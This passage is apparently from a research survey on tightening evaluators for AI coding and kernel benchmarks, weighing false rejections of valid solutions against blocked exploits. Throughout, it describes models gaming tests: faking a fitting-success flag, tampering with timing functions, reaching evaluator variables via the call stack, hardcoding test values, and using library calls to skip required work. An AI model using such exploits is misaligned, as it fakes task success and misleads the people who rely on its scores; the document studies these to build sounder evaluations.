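OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that engineers had already screened for unfair tests. It chose the tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
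|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce details of one implementation ("narrow") | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour the task doesn't describe ("wide") | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| All | 59.4% | 82 |

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests would be most common. The 82 tasks are 16% of the whole benchmark. That share is a minimum, because the tests for a task that o3 always solves may still reject correct approaches that o3 never takes.

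Narrow tests also favour models that have seen the reference solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software introduced a parameter with that name. A model that had never seen the later version could write an equally good fix and fail the tests.

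OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that in 141 of the 731 public tasks (19%), the main problem was that the tests required something the instruction didn't state, such as an exact value, an ordering or a function signature. In another 15, the instruction contradicted the tests.

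Almost all of this strictness comes from the source projects, so the audits can't show how often a test written to block an exploit is too strict.

### Most of the repair tests failed on the reference

Rajan studied tests that a language model wrote to block exploits. Claude Sonnet 4 first tried to exploit 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks by writing patches that passed the tests without fixing the issue. It seemed to succeed on 14 tasks. Rajan chose 11 tasks for repair and had the same model write tests that should fail on the exploits. A gate then ran each new test on the reference patch. If the test failed, the gate discarded it and the model tried again.

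The gate checked 111 tests. Of these, 40 passed on the reference patch, 65 failed, and 6 crashed or never ran. Excluding those 6, 65 of 105 tests (61.9%) rejected the reference patch, the one solution everybody agreed was correct.

These failures seem to come more from simple mistakes than from overly strict requirements. Rajan examined six failing tests from an earlier run without the gate and found a bug in each. One test passed the same argument to a function twice, which raises an error whatever the patch does. Another expected a function that encodes HTML characters to decode them. Adding a test like that would make the task impossible, because it rejects every correct patch. Such tests are also the easiest bad tests to detect, because they fail when run once on the reference patch.

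The 61.9% shouldn't be taken as a general rate. The 105 tests cover only 11 tasks from two projects, astropy and Django, and one model wrote them all. Because each failure led to another attempt, the tasks that the model found hardest probably contributed the most tests. Repair can still succeed despite a high failure rate per attempt. Rajan later applied the gated procedure to 324 wrong fixes in a public training set, and for 290 of them it produced a test that the reference passed and the wrong fix failed.

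### When the supposed exploit is the right answer

The gate protects the reference patch, but it provides no way to determine whether a supposed exploit is really one. On 3 of the 14 tasks where Sonnet 4 seemed to have cheated, the only patches that passed were the reference fix with at most trivial differences in wording. The attacker had been told to avoid the real fix but produced it anyway.

This happened far more often when the attacker didn't know what to avoid. Rajan ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with part of the reference patch in the prompt and three times without it:

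| | Patches that passed the tests | Of these, identical to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker sees part of the reference | 141 | 6 (4%) |
| Attacker doesn't see it | 91 | 28 (31%) |

"Identical" here ignores differences in spacing, comments and one equivalent way of writing a return statement. When a bug needs only a line or two, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the proper fix. The attacker sometimes described its patches this way, labelling one a "minimal true fix". Memorization may also contribute. In its contamination tests, OpenAI got Claude Opus 4.5, from the same family as the attacker, to recall the fix for one of these 49 tasks and quote a comment from it word for word.

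A repair aimed at a patch identical to the reference can't succeed, because any reliable test that blocks one also blocks the other. With the gate in place, the loop keeps writing tests and discarding them, and without it, the owner ends up with a test that rejects the correct patch. Two of the six faulty tests that Rajan examined were aimed at copies of the reference patch, and a model judge had approved both.

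A less obvious kind of mislabelling gets through the gate. Rajan counts a passing patch as an exploit if it behaves differently from the reference on any input that a probe tries. By that definition, Sonnet 5.5 found exploits for 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 tasks in its three runs with the reference excerpt. Only 12, 11 and 9 of those exploits differed from the reference on an input that the issue describes. For the other 53 of the 85, a test of the difference would check behaviour that the issue doesn't specify. Such a test still meets the gate's requirement, because it passes on the reference and fails on the patch.

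One Django issue, for example, concerns callers who supply an empty list of fields. A patch from the first attack handles only an empty list, while the reference handles any empty collection. Rajan read the patch and called it borderline, but it fails once an owner adds a test with an empty tuple.

Not every patch of this kind is valid, though. Another one also differs from the reference only on inputs that the issue doesn't describe, but it is obviously a cheat because it works only for the database name used in the tests. Someone has to read the patch and the issue to tell a cheat from a valid solution.

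### Asking a judge whether a test works

In Rajan's repair loop, a model judge decided whether each new test would block its exploit. The judge read the code and voted three times, without running anything. Rajan then ran every judged test on both the reference and the exploit, in four versions of the loop. The table covers the tests the judge accepted.

| Version | Judge says "blocks" | Right | Wrong: test fails on the reference | Wrong: test passes on both | Undecidable |
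|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 24 | 5 | 14 | 0 | 5 |
| Gate | 26 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| Gate, reworded retry prompt | 24 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Gate, one vote instead of three | 18 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| All | 92 | 31 | 14 | 16 | 31 |

Running the code could settle 61 of the 92 claims, and the judge was right about 31 of those 61 (51%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 39% to 63%.

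Without the gate, of the 19 claims by the judge that execution could check, 14 were wrong, always because the test rejected the reference. With the gate, the judge was right in 26 of 42 cases, and the tests in the other 16 blocked nothing. Such tests don't reject valid solutions, but they leave the owner believing that an exploit has been blocked. Without the gate, the judge reported that 7 of the 8 tasks with real exploits were repaired, but execution confirmed only one, and no version repaired more than two.

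The comparison between versions is rough because a file mix-up led the gated versions to write their tests against 20 exploit texts, 19 of which differed from the patches Rajan had verified. The mix-up affects how many repairs succeeded, but not the finding that a judge's opinion is a poor substitute for running a test twice.

### What passing the reference leaves open

Requiring a new test to pass on the reference solution takes little effort and catches many faulty tests, but it checks only one valid solution. A test that rejects 30% of valid solutions would still accept a randomly chosen one 70% of the time. The reference is probably even more likely to pass, because the test's writer has often read it.

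In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the rule misses. They collected 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches for 619 tasks, an average of 45 correct patches per task. They then had coding agents write a test suite for each issue and ran every suite on every patch. The table shows four of the agents, named by model.

| Model | Suites that fail on the bug and pass on the reference | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with every verdict right |
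|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's suites were the best at rejecting incorrect patches, but they accepted only half of the correct ones. That figure includes suites that failed on the reference, which the rule would have removed. The published figures still give a lower bound for the suites the rule would have kept. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 367 suites that failed on the bug and passed on the reference, but only 177 of all its suites accepted every correct patch. So at least 190 of the 367, or 52%, met the usual standard but rejected at least one correct patch. For Claude Opus 5, the same calculation gives at least 228 of 422.

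One of these suites is for Caddy, a web server. The issue is a request for a setting that accepts several network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's suite failed the buggy code and passed the reference solution, but it also required an error when the setting was empty, a requirement that isn't in the issue. The suite accepted 49.1% of the correct patches.

The Caddy case also shows a weakness in the labels. Lu and colleagues call a patch correct if it passes the benchmark's official tests. The official Caddy tests check the order of the addresses, which the issue doesn't specify either. GPT-5.6 Sol's suite didn't check the order, so it accepted a patch that is labeled incorrect but may be valid. Lu and colleagues screened out tasks whose official tests looked tied to one implementation, but some overly strict tests evidently remain.

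Two more features of the study limit how well its results apply to tightening. Lu and colleagues removed the issues that test-writing agents found easy, so the rates are for harder tasks. The agents also wrote their test suites to check a fix, without a known exploit to block. Tests aimed at one known exploit could be narrower and reject less correct code, or they could check for incidental features of the exploit and reject more.

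The reference patch can even be the worse answer. Of the training patches that Rajan compared with their reference fixes, 15 differ because they follow the issue more closely. In those cases, a test based on the reference's behaviour would pass the gate and reject the better patch.

### Checks that go beyond the reference

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, tried to filter out tests that are tied to the reference patch. They start by making small changes to the reference that should break it, and keep the altered versions that still pass the original tests. Each survivor points to a gap in the tests. They found at least one for 385 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A model then writes new tests that interact with the program only through its public functions, and each test must meet three conditions:

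- It passes on the reference patch.
- It fails on at least one of the surviving altered versions.
- It still passes after a program has rewritten the reference without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables or turning one kind of loop into another.

The model that wrote the tests then screens the remaining ones and removes any that look specific to the reference. Of 1,316 candidate tests, 1,014 were left, spread over 211 tasks.

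The rewrites catch a test that depends on how the reference is written, but not one that depends on an arbitrary choice in what the reference does, because every rewrite makes the same choice. In the Mac example, all the rewrites would still report "Sample", so a test that rejects "Sample.app" would pass on each of them. Only the screening could stop such a test, and it relies on the judgement of the model that wrote the test.

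Still, the measured damage was small. Li and colleagues reran the patches of ten leading repair agents, and the new tests rejected 329 that had passed before. They read a random 66 of these and report that all were invalid, although their discussion of limitations mentions one ambiguous case. If one of the 66 rejections was false, the same rate implies about 5 false rejections among the 329. The ten agents had roughly 3,850 passing patches in total, so the new tests would have added only about 0.1 percentage points to the false rejection rate. Even at the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for one case in 66, about 8%, the increase would be below one point.

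This is one of the few before-and-after measurements of added tests, and the result is encouraging, though it probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The people who judged the rejections had built the tests, and they could see the reference patch while judging. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested had seen some of these tasks and fixes in training. Patches from such models may resemble the reference more than independent work would, so an over-specific test may reject fewer of them.

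The verdict "invalid" is also debatable. In one Django task, the reference patch changes how a function escapes apostrophes and updates a second function that reverses the escaping. Some agents changed only the first function. Li and colleagues treat that as an incorrect fix and wrote a test to catch it. Rajan read three patches with the same omission and called each one borderline. The test seems fair, because a patch that leaves the two functions inconsistent has broken something, whether or not the issue mentions it. The second group of SWE-bench tests exists to enforce the same principle.

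*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) ties each rejection to a stated requirement instead. The reference solution must pass a new suite in three fresh runs, which helps to remove tests that fail at random, and the original code must fail it. The suite must also reject mutants, which are deliberately faulty patches that each violate one requirement. A rejection counts only if it comes from a test for that requirement. The model that writes the tests has no access to the mutants' code. If a mutant passes, the model is told which requirement it violates, what input triggers the fault and what goes wrong. It therefore can't write a test that recognises a mutant by some incidental feature, as a benchmark owner working from a collection of exploits easily might. However, the reference is the only valid solution used to check the suite.

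*SWE-Bench Pro V2* took the opposite approach and left the tests almost entirely alone. If a test required something that the instruction didn't state, the engineers added it to the instruction. The Mac task now says to remove the ".app" ending. If they couldn't state the requirement without giving the solution away, they dropped the task. They approved an edited instruction only after a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, wrote a solution from the text alone that passed the hidden tests. That adds a second valid solution, written by someone who could not have copied the reference. Of the 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had never been solved by any agent, and all the frontier systems now solve 15. Part of the improvement may come from clearer instructions making the work easier.

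Leaving the tests alone avoids new false rejections, but the tests can still be exploited. The engineers added one assertion and no new tests, and they discarded 33 tasks whose tests checked too little. Rajan then attacked 100 of the 642 remaining tasks and found exploits for 23. Each of those 23 now has an additional test that the reference solution passes and the exploit fails.

For DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering tasks, Rajan ran the added tests for eight tasks on every patch that had passed before. The tests rejected 31 of 437 patches. Model reviewers had already judged 12 of these to be wrong, and nobody has reviewed the other 19. If all 19 are wrong too, the tests rejected no valid patches. If all 19 are valid, and so is every patch the tests still accept, the tests rejected 19 of 425 valid patches, or 4.5%. The hacker-fixer loop of Zhong and colleagues makes a similar check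 with its honest solver, and an evaluator's owner who has stored many valid solutions can replay all of them.

### Competition problems, where both errors are measurable

Programming competitions avoid several of these difficulties. A submission reads some input and prints an answer, so no test can depend on the name of an internal function, and the problem statement usually specifies the behaviour completely. The competition sites also have their own tests, which give a verdict independent of the evaluator.

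He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, used those verdicts to measure both errors. Their simplest tests use small inputs that a language model writes directly. The researchers then add larger random inputs and inputs designed to make slow or carelessly written programs fail. These harder tests target wrong programs in general rather than cheating, but they may also reject valid programs.

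A correct program can fail an added test if the input breaks the problem's rules, if the expected output is wrong, or if several outputs are right but the test accepts only one. He et al. use a generated program to check that every input is legal. They take the expected outputs from up to eight human-written solutions, and count a problem's tests as reliable only if two of the solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs. For the 25.4% of problems where comparing text isn't enough, a special function decides whether two outputs are equivalent.

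The next table compares the simple tests with the full set, on the same programs. The figures are averages over four levels of difficulty.

| Who wrote the programs | Passes that are correct: simple tests | Passes that are correct: full set | False rejection rate: simple tests | False rejection rate: full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 42.4% | 79.2% | 7.7% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 53.1% | 81.5% | 2.8% | 4.7% |
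| GPT-4o | 80.9% | 93.2% | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| People | 62.7% | 79.1% | 5.8% | 7.0% |

The harder tests made a pass far more trustworthy but raised the false rejection rate by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points. He and colleagues say the increase always stays within 1%, which isn't true of three of the four rows. The increase was larger than average on the hardest problems, where the false rejection rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7% for GPT-4o's programs and from 1.4% to 6.1% for the larger Qwen model's. Large inputs may push some correct programs past the time limit, although the study doesn't break down the causes.

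Even so, an owner would usually accept this trade, and better tests can sometimes avoid it. TACO, an older collection of tests for the same problems, rejected between 21% and 25% of the models' correct programs. It also seems to have accepted more wrong programs than the full set did, since a smaller share of the programs it passed were correct. Replacing a suite's bad tests can therefore reduce both kinds of error.

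He and colleagues also trained a small model by reinforcement learning on about 5,000 problems, once with each collection of tests. On 105 new problems, the model solved 38.5% at the first attempt before training, 37.0% after training with TACO's tests and 39.4% after training with the harder ones. The difference between the two trained models is less than three problems, but with ten attempts per problem it was wider, at 57.1% against 64.8%. TACO's tests reject more correct programs and also accept more wrong ones, so the experiment can't separate the harm done by each error.

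## Restrictions on what a submission may do or hand over

Tests check what a program does, so they offer little protection against a submission that interferes with the testing. A harder test case won't stop a program that can alter the clock that times it or read the expected answer from the evaluator's memory. Evaluator owners therefore also restrict which functions a submission may call, what it may access or change while it runs, and which files it may hand over for grading. These restrictions reject a submission for how it works, so they can also reject a valid solution that works the same way as an exploit.

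Much of the evidence comes from GPU kernels, small programs that carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. In KernelBench, a benchmark for these kernels, the evaluator compiles the submitted kernel and compares its output with that of a reference written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. It then measures how much faster the kernel runs than the reference.

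### Four kinds of restriction

*Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) describes an evaluator that checks the source code for banned functions before running it. The main function may call only the custom kernel and a short list of utilities for allocating memory and reshaping data. The evaluator rejects a submission if its main function does heavy computation through PyTorch. It also rejects a submission as a placeholder if its kernels only load values and store them again. Taken literally, that rule would reject a correct kernel for a task that only rearranges data, such as transposing a matrix. Each rejection comes with a suggested repair, so a model that gets several rounds can sometimes recover by rewriting valid code in an approved form.

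Isolation runs the submission in a separate process or container, where it can't reach the evaluator. An integrity check looks for tampering, for example by recording the identity of the timing functions before the submission loads and comparing them afterwards. The risk of false rejections from any restriction depends on how many valid solutions need what it forbids. An integrity check on the timing functions should cause few, because a valid kernel has little reason to replace them.

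A transfer limit controls which files move from the model's workspace to the grading environment. Zeng and colleagues run the reference solution once, note which files it changes, and use those locations to make a deliberately generous list of what to copy into a separate container. A valid solution that writes its result somewhere else, or depends on a package installed only in its own workspace, may arrive incomplete. On 102 command-line tasks, this kind of isolation alone did not visibly reduce honest passes for any of three models, but the tasks had already passed a check that an honest model could still solve them after the conversion.

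### The same feature in exploits and valid work

*KernelAudit* (Li, Song et al., 2026) describes a library call that is an exploit in one task and permitted in another. One task asks for a custom kernel that adds two arrays, so calling the library's addition routine avoids the work. Another asks for a custom matrix multiplication and explicitly allows the library routine for a small addition at the end. Banning the routine rejects valid solutions to the multiplication task, while allowing it everywhere lets exploits through on the addition task. A list of forbidden names is therefore not enough, because whether the call is an exploit depends on what it contributes to the answer.

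A kernel that works only for one input size may be exploiting a benchmark that never varies the size, or it may be a legitimate optimisation for a size the task fixes. In *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), two model judges reviewed 453 fast kernels and both flagged the same six. Four were exploits and two were legitimate specialisations. A rule against fixed sizes would have rejected those two as well.

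Lower numerical precision is harder to classify. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that its checks rejected 589 submissions (14.5% of the total), 259 of which computed in lower precision and converted the result back. Zhong and colleagues include this practice in their collection of known exploits but call it partly defensible. Whether those 259 rejections were false depends on what precision the tasks required.

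Some owners make permanent rules against individual exploits. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues describe defences for live kernel competitions in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*. A model judge looks for cheating, and its most confident findings become fixed rules. The share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% of 141,800 to 0.37% of 40,998, but these figures don't show how many valid kernels the rules blocked.

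### What restrictions cost in existing evaluators

Li and colleagues ran six existing evaluators on 716 kernels and compared the verdicts with their own audit. The audit labelled 172 kernels clean, and each evaluator rejected between 9 and 21 of them, or 5.2% to 12.2%. Four of the evaluators use the same numerical tolerance but restrict different things, so comparing them shows roughly how the restrictions affect the number of clean kernels rejected. The counts below are sums of the published results for each collection of kernels.

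| Evaluator | Restriction on means | Clean kernels rejected (of 172) | Violating kernels accepted (of 397) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelGYM | None | 9 (5.2%) | 330 (83%) |
| DeepReinforce | Checks on timing, threads and delayed work | 11 (6.4%) | 269 (68%) |
| MusaCoder | Scan of the source for high-level library calls | 14 (8.1%) | 169 (43%) |
| CUDA-Agent | Blocks a family of library functions at run time | 15 (8.7%) | 203 (51%) |

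The two evaluators with bans rejected five or six more clean kernels than KernelGYM did, a difference of about three percentage points, and accepted far fewer kernels that broke the rules. That looks like a reasonable tradeoff. Robust-kbench rejected the most clean kernels, 21. It doesn't restrict what a submission may do, but its numerical tolerance is a thousand times tighter than that of these four. So on this set of kernels, strict numerical comparison may well have rejected more valid work than the bans did.

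This comparison covers inherited strictness, but the evaluators also differ in other ways, and a rejection may mean only that the evaluator couldn't run the kernel. The audit passed only an estimated 63% of the kernels that human reviewers considered clean, partly because its policy forbids library calls that the reviewers accepted. Measuring the effect of a new restriction requires testing the same evaluator before and after the restriction is added.

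### The hacker-fixer loop

Zhong and colleagues made such measurements in June 2026, when they automated the tightening as a loop. Before the loop starts, an honest solver gets up to four attempts at the unmodified task. If it fails them all, the loop skips that task. Each round of the loop has three steps.

1. **Attack.** A model called the hacker tries to earn full credit without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts, and before each retry it reads summaries of the ones that failed. If all three fail, the loop ends.
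2. **Patch.** A second model, the fixer, reads a record of the successful attack and edits the evaluator to block it. It may change the tests and the environment in which the task runs, but not the instructions. It can also declare that the supposed attack was a valid solution.
3. **Check.** The solver attempts the task once with the patched evaluator. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the loop discards the patch and gives the fixer a record of the failure for the next try.

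The loop allows up to ten rounds of attack and repair. To find more exploits, Zhong and colleagues let the hacker read the evaluator's code for the first eight rounds and gave the fixers a shared pool, where a fixer working on one task can deposit general defences for others to adopt. When new defences appear in the pool, a task may skip the attack for a round and import them instead, which the researchers call syncing.

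The solver's single attempt will catch a patch that breaks everything, but it is likely to miss gradual losses. Suppose each patch rejects 3% of the valid solutions that the evaluator still accepts. A solver that otherwise always succeeds will pass any one of these patches 97% of the time. After ten of them, the evaluator accepts only 74% of valid solutions. A solver with a favourite approach gives even less protection, because the patches can rule out every other approach without making it fail.

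### KernelBench with only the reference as a check

On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver with the reference solution to save effort. They ran the loop on 100 tasks that share an evaluator and tested the result on one of them, multiplying two square matrices. The hacker and fixer were both Gemini 3 Flash. Two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, supplied the test submissions: attacks based on published exploits, attacks without such hints, and honest attempts.

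Two rates summarise the results. The attack success rate is the share of deliberate attempts to cheat that earn credit, and the benign solve rate is the share of honest attempts that the evaluator accepts. Each cell gives the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro first and Claude Opus 4.7 second.

| Version of the evaluator | Attack success, with hints | Attack success, no hints | Benign solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
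| Original | 62% / 44% | 76% / 61% | 98% / 90% |
| Iteration 5, raw | 5% / 15% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 0% |
| Iteration 5, relaxed | 41% / 15% | 61% / 2% | 98% / 92% |
| Iteration 8, raw | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Iteration 11, raw | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 94% / 22% |
| Iteration 13 (final), raw | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Iteration 13 (final), relaxed | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 98% / 92% |

The raw final evaluator blocked every attack in the test but also every honest attempt, so its 0% attack success rate doesn't show that it can distinguish the two. Iteration 5 was worse because it accepted 15% of Opus's hinted attacks and none of the honest work from either model.

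One of the two defences that made valid submissions fail disabled Python's tools for reading the call stack, the record a running program keeps of which function called which. The fixers added it because a submission can use the call stack to reach the evaluator's own variables. But `load_inline`, the standard PyTorch interface for custom GPU code, also reads the call stack to find the file it has to compile. The task instructions demonstrate `load_inline`, so a model that followed the example wrote a kernel that couldn't load. The reference solution kept passing because it doesn't use `load_inline`.

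The other defence ran each timed trial in a new thread (a separate line of execution) to stop submissions from hiding work in the background. This broke programs that open their own connection to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. Such a program typically opens the connection on its first run, and the connection no longer works in the next thread. Programs that use PyTorch's shared connection were unaffected.

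### A repair that syncing undid

The loop partly corrected itself at iteration 11, a syncing round, which involves no attack. After importing the latest defences, the fixer, without being told to, wrote a small test program that used `load_inline`, found that it failed, and narrowed the call-stack defence until the program worked. Gemini's benign solve rate rose from 0% to 94% while attack success stayed at 0%.

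Opus's rate rose only to 22%, because the fresh threads were still in place and Opus tended to open its own cuBLAS connection. Gemini's lead over Opus grew from 8 percentage points in the original evaluator to 72 at iteration 11. Anyone who compared the two models with the later evaluator would have concluded that Opus was poor at writing kernels, when the difference came mostly from how each model connects to a library. An owner who tested that evaluator only on Gemini's work would have thought it was nearly fine.

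The correction lasted one round. When the fixer synced again at iterations 12 and 13, the pool still held the broad version of the defence, from tasks where no fixer had run such a test. The broad version overwrote the narrow one, and the benign solve rate returned to 0%. Nothing in the loop required a patch to keep `load_inline` working. If the acceptance check had included one stored kernel that used `load_inline`, it would have rejected every patch that broke the interface, whichever task the patch came from.

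A run without the pool supports this explanation. It ended with attack success of 2% or less, and its benign solve rates of 98% and 90% matched the original evaluator's, with no relaxation reported. Sharing defences through the pool saves effort, but it also spreads their false rejections.

### Relaxing two defences

Zhong and colleagues repaired the final evaluator with one more call to the fixer. They gave the fixer the evaluator's code and one legitimate kernel that had failed, and asked for the smallest edit that would let the kernel pass. The fixer removed both defences. Benign solve rates rose to 98% and 92%, and attack success stayed at 0% with and without hints. The fixer was never given the published exploits, so it couldn't have tailored its edits to the attack test. The benign solve rates are a less independent test, because the example kernel used cuBLAS the way Opus tends to.

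At iteration 5, the same edit also restored honest passes, but Gemini's attack success rose from 5% to 41% with hints and from 0% to 61% without. The raw version had apparently been blocking many of those attacks only because it blocked almost everything Gemini submitted. By iteration 8, narrower defences blocked the same attacks. An owner who relaxes a restriction therefore has to measure attack success again, because earlier results may have depended on the restriction being too broad.

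It is also debatable whether all the recovered passes were valid. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists calling cuBLAS instead of writing a kernel as one way models avoid the challenge. Between the raw iteration 11 and the relaxed final version, Opus gained 35 accepted kernels out of 50, and many of them probably relied on cuBLAS for the multiplication. Zhong and colleagues count these as honest solutions. Under the stricter KernelBench reading they are exploits, and the thread defence was right to reject them, though for an unrelated reason. The stricter reading does not justify the call-stack defence's rejections, because that defence blocked the method given in the instructions.

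### Terminal Bench with an honest solver

The second experiment used Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and had a real solver in the loop. Gemini 3 Flash played all three roles on 77 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro then made three honest attempts and three unhinted attacks per task on each version of the evaluator, plus eight attacks based on published exploits.

| | Original | After the loop | p |
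|---|---|---|---|
| Unhinted attacks that succeed | 39.2% | 16.7% | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Tasks where at least one unhinted attack succeeds | 55.8% | 30.3% | |
| Honest attempts that pass | 76.1% | 65.2% | 0.011 |
| Tasks where at least one honest attempt passes | 84.4% | 74.0% | 0.112 |

The success rate of attacks that followed published exploits also fell, from about 50% to 39%. The solver prevented a collapse like the one on KernelBench, but the benign solve rate still fell by 10.9 points. With about 230 attempts on each version, the 95% confidence interval for that drop is roughly 3 to 19 points.

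The fall in solved tasks, from 65 to 57, was not statistically significant, but this is weak reassurance because the test treats the two figures as if they came from unrelated sets of tasks, when both cover the same 77. A paired test would compare the number of tasks lost with the number gained. An exact version would give p = 0.008 if eight tasks were lost and none gained, but p = 0.13 if fifteen were lost and seven gained. Zhong and colleagues report only the totals, so either is possible.

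One of the patches shows how an honest attempt can fail. The task was to debug a program for logistic regression, a method that fits weights *w* to predict a yes-or-no outcome. Attackers had faked the flag that reports successful fitting. The fixer responded with a test that compares the program's gradient, the direction in which it adjusts the weights, with the reference. Some honest attempts had added regularisation, a common penalty on large weights. With a penalty of strength λ, the two gradients are

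$$g_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{n}X^\top(\sigma(Xw) - y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad g_{\text{reg}} = g_{\text{ref}} + \lambda w$$

Here *X* holds the *n* data points, *y* their outcomes, and σ turns scores into probabilities. The gradients differ whenever the weights aren't zero, so the new test rejects a regularised program even if its gradient is correct for its own objective. A test could instead compare each program's gradient with a numerical estimate computed from that program's objective. This would accept both versions and still catch a broken gradient, though it would need a separate check that the fitted model predicts well. If the instructions had ruled out regularisation, the rejection would have been correct.

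Zhong and colleagues also varied the loop. The next table counts individual attempts, and its first row combines the original results from three runs.

| Version of the loop | Attack success, with hints | Attack success, no hints | Benign solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patches | 51.6% | 42.3% | 79.2% |
| Hacker reads the evaluator, shared pool | 39.5% | 16.9% | 64.8% |
| Hacker reads the evaluator, no pool | 45.9% | 24.0% | 72.6% |
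| Hacker can't read it, shared pool | 56.2% | 22.3% | 77.0% |

The last version achieved about four-fifths of the full loop's reduction in unhinted attacks and lost only 2.2 points of honest passes, compared with 14.5 for the full loop. However, attacks based on published exploits became more successful (first column). Zhong and colleagues suggest that a hacker without access to the code never found those exploits, so the fixer left them open and added new machinery that those exploits could use. The version without the pool fell between the other two on hinted attacks and honest passes, but it stopped the fewest unhinted attacks. An owner has to decide which attacks matter before choosing among the three.

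### What a fall in honest passes can be blamed on

Honest attempts can fail because the model made a mistake, so the benign solve rate isn't 1 minus the false rejection rate. On Terminal Bench, 23.9% of honest attempts failed before any patch. If both versions had graded the same solutions, the fall from 76.1% to 65.2% would mean that the patches rejected about 14% of the honest work that used to pass. But each version graded new attempts, so some of the fall may come from differences between the attempts.

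Running new attempts was sensible because the fixer could change the environment as well as the tests. If a patch removes a tool from the workspace, regrading old solutions won't show that the task has become harder. Terminal-Bench now numbers its releases on this principle. A change to the evaluator calls for regrading stored work, and a change to the environment, prompt or resources calls for running the models again. However, a drop measured on new attempts reflects extra difficulty and chance as well as false rejections.

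Scores vary considerably by chance from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified and found that the score from a single run varies by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Zhong and colleagues' data vary by a similar amount. Their main run gave 76.1% for the original evaluators and the three runs together gave 79.2%, so the other two must have averaged about 81% with nothing changed. Measured from the combined figure, the loss is 14.5 points instead of 10.9. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a loss of either size, but it makes the exact size uncertain.

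Limits on memory and processing power can also reject valid solutions. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports a 6-point difference in Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores between strict limits and none. The strict setting stopped a container as soon as it exceeded its allocation. In one task, some models began by installing a large set of data-science packages and ran out of memory before writing any code, while others wrote the mathematics themselves and stayed within the limit. Nobody added these limits to stop cheating, but they reject one valid approach and favour another, as a ban would. Comparing scores from before and after an evaluator is tightened requires the same limits in both runs.

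Some lost passes may also be correct rejections, because loose tests can pass an honest but wrong solution that a better test should fail. Zhong and colleagues had a model judge search the honest passes for exploits. It flagged five, and when they read these, they found one mistaken flag and four borderline cases. Leaving out all five barely changes the fall, which becomes 10.5 points, so cheating by the honest solver doesn't explain the loss. But a search for exploits wouldn't find honest mistakes, and the published rates don't separate those from valid solutions.

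The KernelBench result supports a much firmer conclusion. Zhong and colleagues scored the same stored kernels with every version of the evaluator, so new attempts couldn't affect the comparison. They also explained how each of the two defences broke working code, and when they removed both, the rejected kernels passed again. But the test covers only about a hundred honest kernels for a single matrix operation, and other operations may depend on features that nobody tested.

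The same approach would work for much of Terminal Bench. An owner could store the honest attempts that passed the original evaluator, regrade them with each patch removed in turn, and have someone read the ones whose verdict changes. Testing patches to the environment would still require several new runs per task, with and without the patch.

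## Rubric changes that penalise good answers

A program can't check some work, such as essays or answers to medical questions, against a key, so developers often write a rubric and have a model judge whether the work meets each criterion. When the models being graded learn to meet the criteria without giving good answers, developers revise the rubric.

### From criteria to a score

The usual score is a weighted average. If criterion j has weight wⱼ, and sⱼ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, then

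$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Some owners set a threshold that turns the score into a pass or a fail. Others require certain items. The rubric-writing instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) define an essential item as one whose omission invalidates the response. A rubric can also subtract points for faults, or contain void items, which can set the whole score to zero. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a method that revises rubrics during training, multiplies the average by the verdict on each void item, so a single verdict of 0 makes the whole score 0.

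Suppose a valid answer meets nine ordinary criteria worth one point each, but the judge wrongly decides that it breaks a tenth item, which the owner added to stop an exploit.

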